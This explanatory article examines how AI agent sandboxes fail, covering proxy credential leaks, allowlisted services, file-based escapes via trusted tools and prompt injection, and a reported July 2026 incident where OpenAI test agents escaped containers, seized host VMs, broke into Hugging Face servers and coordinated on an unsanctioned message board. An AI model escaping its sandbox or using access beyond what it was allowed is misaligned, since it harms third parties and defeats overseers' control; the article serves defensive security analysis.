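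A sandbox can also fail when its virtual machine works as intended and nothing escapes, as a flaw in Docker Sandboxes showed. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs and keeps the developer's passwords and keys outside them. A proxy on the host adds the right key to each permitted request, so the agent can use a service without holding the key. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes how an add-on that the developer had once approved could make the proxy send a real key to an attacker. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that the flaw affected connections to 13 services and that Docker released a fix on 30 November 2026.

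### Permitted services

A sandbox without a network connection can't install packages or query another system, so many hosts permit a few connections. Each permitted service becomes part of the boundary. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that people usually judge a network allowlist entry by what data could leave through it, and overlook that code which takes over the service can reach everything the service can.

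OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes in July 2026, during tests of how well models exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in containers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but they could install software through an internal package service that was connected to it. On 8 July, agents began using a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. The next day, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through the package service instead.

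Over the following days, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using passwords and keys that people had accidentally exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and investigated the incident independently, reports that the agents coordinated the hack on an unsanctioned message board.

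The agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to their test tasks, although nobody had instructed them to attack it. OpenAI had disabled some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The incident is therefore an example of an adversarial generator pursuing its own aims without an outsider steering it.

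OpenAI later removed the package service from this environment, required a microVM for every workload and at first blocked all outgoing connections. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026), which explains the design of Vercel's product, describes a less drastic measure. The host can install packages during a trusted setup phase, then cut off access to the package service before any generated code runs. That would close the route OpenAI's agents took, except in tasks that need new packages partway through.

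Vercel's sandbox also has a firewall on the host that checks each connection's destination against an allowlist. Two months after Tuttle's article, the security startup AIR reported a way past it. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) explains that sandboxed code could make an approved server pass data to an unapproved one. The sandbox contacted only the approved server, so the firewall did not block the connection. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited this, and said Vercel still needed time to develop a fix.

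A script can leak data through an approved service even if the service has no flaw. If the allowlist contains a website where anyone can store files, the script can upload tenant 7's orders to a stranger's account there. The host can reduce this risk by also limiting which requests the script may make to that website.

### Files that trusted software acts on later

Coding agents can usually change files only in the developer's project folder. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, report seven ways around such restrictions that the security company Pillar found in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In four of the seven, the agent only wrote a file inside the folder, as the sandbox allowed. A program outside the sandbox, such as the developer's code editor, later ran the file or treated it as trusted settings.

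A project folder contains many such files, because developers have long used them to tell their tools how to build and test a program. The tools were designed on the assumption that a person wrote or reviewed the instructions. When an agent writes them, a prompt injection can cause a command to run with all of the developer's permissions, possibly long after the agent has finished.

The other three findings had different causes. One sandbox relied on a denylist of operating-system features, several products let the agent reach a Docker service with more privileges than the agent had, and one product approved commands by name without properly checking their options. The vendors fixed five of the seven. Google gave the two in Antigravity a lower priority because it considered them hard to exploit. Pillar sells a product that monitors these handovers, so it has an interest in presenting them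 as a general problem, but the vendors' fixes support its findings.

The order-management assistant would face the same problem if its script produced a spreadsheet. Spreadsheets can contain formulas and small programs, which would run on the employee's computer, outside the microVM. The host could instead accept only plain names and numbers from the script and build the spreadsheet itself.

### Was poor configuration to blame?

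In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder argues that these incidents are weak evidence about sandboxes in general. He writes that many sandboxes are badly built and that the July incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured one.

SandboxEscapeBench fits this argument best, since every planted weakness was a known mistake or flaw that careful settings and timely updates would remove. The July incident fits only partly. OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the package service. When a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the service, and it tightened the settings before resuming the tests two days later. The agents then escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw. Stricter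 settings might have slowed them, but only removing the service was sure to close that route.

The argument fails for most of the other cases. Vercel's customers could have set up their allowlists as intended and still been exposed to AIR's attack. The developers in Pillar's cases would have been using the products as supplied. PwnEscape leaked memory from a production host that nobody had misconfigured, although the complete takeover depended on an unsafe setup.

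The TechRadar article recommends a public scoring system, the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which rates each layer of a sandbox from 0 (no enforcement) to 4. A 4 means that the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox, as with microVMs and proxies that hold credentials. But PwnEscape got past a microVM, and the Docker flaw was in how a proxy handled credentials. A layer can therefore earn a 4 for its design and still have bugs in its code.

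Isolation is still sound in principle. A script can do almost no harm if the boundary has no flaws, the script has no outside connections and nobody acts on its output. But few useful sandboxes meet all three conditions, so a host needs a second, independent control in case the first fails. OpenAI drew the same conclusion from its incident.

A host also has to notice when a boundary fails, and the scoring system doesn't measure how quickly the host notices. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July, but OpenAI didn't begin to contain them until 20 July. The Coder executive thinks people would react too slowly, and therefore wants automatic shutdown built into the systems that run the models.
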